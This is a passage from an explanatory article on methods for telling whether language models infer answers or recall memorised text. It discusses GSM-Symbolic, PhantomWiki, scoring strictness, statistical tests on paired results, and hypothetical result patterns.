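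Strict scoring may also have lowered the results. Borah and colleagues required an exact match apart from capitalisation and punctuation. On the original family puzzles, GPT-5 scored 52% without worked examples and 73% with a few. The examples may have helped it reason, shown it how to phrase the answer, or both. BRINK had to correct the opposite problem, overly lenient scoring. Checking a sample of replies by hand would reveal either kind of error.

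Borah and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B for memorisation, using a method that estimates from a model's confidence whether it has seen a text before. On a scale where 50% is chance, the original family puzzles scored 55–60% and the longer rewordings reached 82%. The researchers interpret the higher score as greater reliance on memorised text. But Llama couldn't have memorised puzzles written after its training, so the scores probably reflect something else, such as repeated phrases.

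### Removing the ambiguous questions

The dispute over GSM-Symbolic shows how much such details can matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple created it in 2024 from school maths problems. In one version, they added a statement meant to be irrelevant, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. They took this as evidence that models match patterns rather than reason.

A rerun in March 2026 tested GPT-4o again, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the problems with added statements, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, 945 of which were usable. These new problems lowered accuracy almost as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added statement was irrelevant, and only 117 problems passed. On those, accuracy fell by no more than 2 points, and no model's drop was statistically significant.

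One rejected problem was to find a basketball player's total points, with an added statement that three of his baskets had been reclassified from three points to two. A careful reader might well adjust the total. In a problem that passed, the added statement was that some of the boys were siblings of some of the girls, which can't affect a count of children.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that ambiguity caused much of the reported drop. The new statements may differ from Apple's, and 117 problems are too few to exclude a loss of a few points. The choice of auditor also affected which problems were kept. A second model, Claude Opus, kept 36% of them while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, and the two agreed only modestly (kappa 0.32), although the losses were statistically indistinguishable from zero under either. A more serious problem is that a language model may call a statement ambiguous because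 the statement misled it, and its audit would then remove the problems that expose this weakness. People should therefore do the checking, before they see which problems the models got wrong.

A human comparison is also useful for questions that are clear but tricky. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing one word in a problem about cause and effect led people and models to make similar mistakes. People may also lose accuracy when IDs replace names, so the human participants should answer both the named and the ID versions.

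### Worlds generated for each test

Researchers can avoid leaked test questions by generating new data every time. Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomWiki*, do this with a program that invents a community of people:

1. It generates family trees and friendships, and gives everyone a name, a date of birth, a job and a hobby.
2. It writes a short article about each person from fixed templates.
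3. It combines question templates to produce questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?"
4. It translates each question into Prolog, which finds all the right answers from the facts and rules.

The Prolog step guarantees that the facts determine the answers. Rerunning the same program after a renaming would show whether the questions are still answerable.

The design also varies the difficulty of reasoning and retrieval separately. The articles mention only immediate relatives, so a question about a nephew takes two steps and a question about a second cousin takes five. A larger community means more articles to search. The table gives F1 scores for Llama-3.3-70B when it received all the articles in its prompt, the results of a single search, or tools for repeated searches.

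| People | All articles supplied | One search | Repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.4 | 20.0 | 35.8 |
| 500 | 26.0 | 11.5 | 35.6 |
| 5,000 | too long | 8.7 | 30.9 |

With 50 people, the model had every fact it needed and still scored only 48.4, so missing evidence can't explain those errors. Scores fell as questions required more steps, approaching zero at about 15 steps with the articles supplied and at about 5 with a single search. The other models tested were also from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. Gong and colleagues also limited every reply to 4,096 tokens, which may have cut off the reasoning of one of those models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1.

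PhantomWiki is well suited to the control task in which the model has nothing to recall, but it can't replace the whole experiment because it supplies only the condition without real names. Gu and colleagues point out that a failure on invented data alone is ambiguous. The reasoning may be too hard for the model, or the model may lack background knowledge it normally uses. Telling these apart requires asking the same questions with real names.

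The invented worlds are also narrow. Most of the questions are about relatives and friends, a subject common in the text models are trained on, and the articles consist of sentences like "The job of David is a farmer." Success on these questions may not carry over to messy company records. Gong and colleagues have not yet tested their claim that PhantomWiki resists memorisation. A model trained on many such worlds couldn't memorise the people in a new one, but it could learn the templates and the common chains of relations.

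### Chance and inconsistency

Because every condition uses the same 100 questions, the researcher can compare results question by question. In the gold-path row of the hypothetical table, the model got 92 right with names and 88 with IDs. Suppose it got 86 right both ways, 6 right only with names, 2 right only with IDs, and 6 wrong both ways. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the eight questions whose outcome changed. Chance would split those eight at least as unevenly as 6 to 2 about 29% of the time, so the 4-point loss could easily be chance.

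The loss with search is much clearer. If 30 questions went from right to wrong and 5 went from wrong to right, chance alone would produce a split this uneven in only about 2 of every 100,000 experiments.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that renaming had no effect. With these numbers, the 95% confidence interval for the gold-path loss runs from about −1.5 to 9.5 points, so the true loss could exceed 9 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of 4 points, the researcher would need about 400 questions.

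One random set of IDs could also be unrepresentative. PhantomWiki gives a rough idea of the risk. Its results average three randomly generated communities, and the small DeepSeek-R1 scored 52.4 with a standard error of 2.6 when given all the articles for 50 people. This implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points between communities. The communities differed in their facts and questions as well as their names, so renaming alone should cause less variation, but a researcher can't know how much without trying several sets. Five sets of IDs would bring the main experiment to 1,800 answers, 300 with real names and 1,500 with IDs. The extra answers don't count as new questions, because a model's answers to five versions of one question are likely to be right or wrong together. For a similar reason, the GSM-Symbolic rerun calculated its error margins from the 100 underlying templates, not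 all 1,000 problems.

Even the newest models are inconsistent on easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% (range 80.5–92.4%) when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

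Some of that fall is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the groups from questions that at least one of five models had failed in four tries, so ordinary questions should cause fewer lapses. And 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which reading triples doesn't require. The scores therefore don't predict how consistent these models would be on a renamed graph.

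The researcher should ask the unchanged questions twice to see how often the outcome changes without any renaming. Suppose it changes for 7 of the 100 questions between two identical runs. The eight changes after renaming the IDs would then be about what inconsistency alone would produce, so it would be a mistake to attribute each of them to the renaming.

### What different results would mean

Results are most informative when they combine several conditions. The table gives four hypothetical sets of results, all from tests with the direct evidence deleted and irrelevant facts added. The last column is the share of questions on which the model uses an altered fact to reach the correct new answer. All figures are percentages except the loss on the control task, which is in points.

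| Pattern | Closed-book, names | Gold path, names | Gold path, IDs | Loss on the task with nothing to recall | Follows an altered fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 40 | 92 | 88 | 3 | 85 |
| Recall | 85 | 87 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Unclear: difficult IDs | 40 | 92 | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| Unclear: difficult questions | 10 | 25 | 20 | 3 | 15 |

The first model can clearly infer answers from facts about unfamiliar entities, and it usually does so with familiar ones too. Its ability to recall 40% of the answers doesn't change that conclusion. If it kept its score when the relation names were replaced with meaningless ones and the prompt stated the rules, that would be evidence of symbolic inference in the strict sense. If its score collapsed, the model would still be using the facts, but with help from what it knows about the relations.

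Supplying the facts barely helps the second model when the entities have their real names. When IDs replace the names, the model fails even though the facts are sufficient, and the control task rules out the IDs themselves as the cause. When the researcher changes a fact, the model rarely gives the new answer. A model could also fail this last test by declining to answer, as Llama often did in GRACE, so the researcher should confirm recall by checking how many of the wrong answers are the real-world ones.

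The third model loses 32 points when IDs replace names, but it loses 30 points on invented data too, so nearly all of the loss could come from handling the IDs. A researcher who ran only an ordinary renaming test might take the loss as proof of memorisation. The researcher should repeat the test with invented names instead of IDs. The result with altered facts suggests that the model infers at least some answers.

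The fourth model loses only 5 points, but its score was already low before the renaming. If a program can answer all the questions, they may be too hard for the model. If the rules are only plausible, like the one about fathers and uncles, the model may instead be rejecting conclusions that don't strictly follow. Adding an instruction to accept the rule would distinguish these explanations. Easier questions with the same kinds of names would show whether renaming has any effect when the model can do the task.
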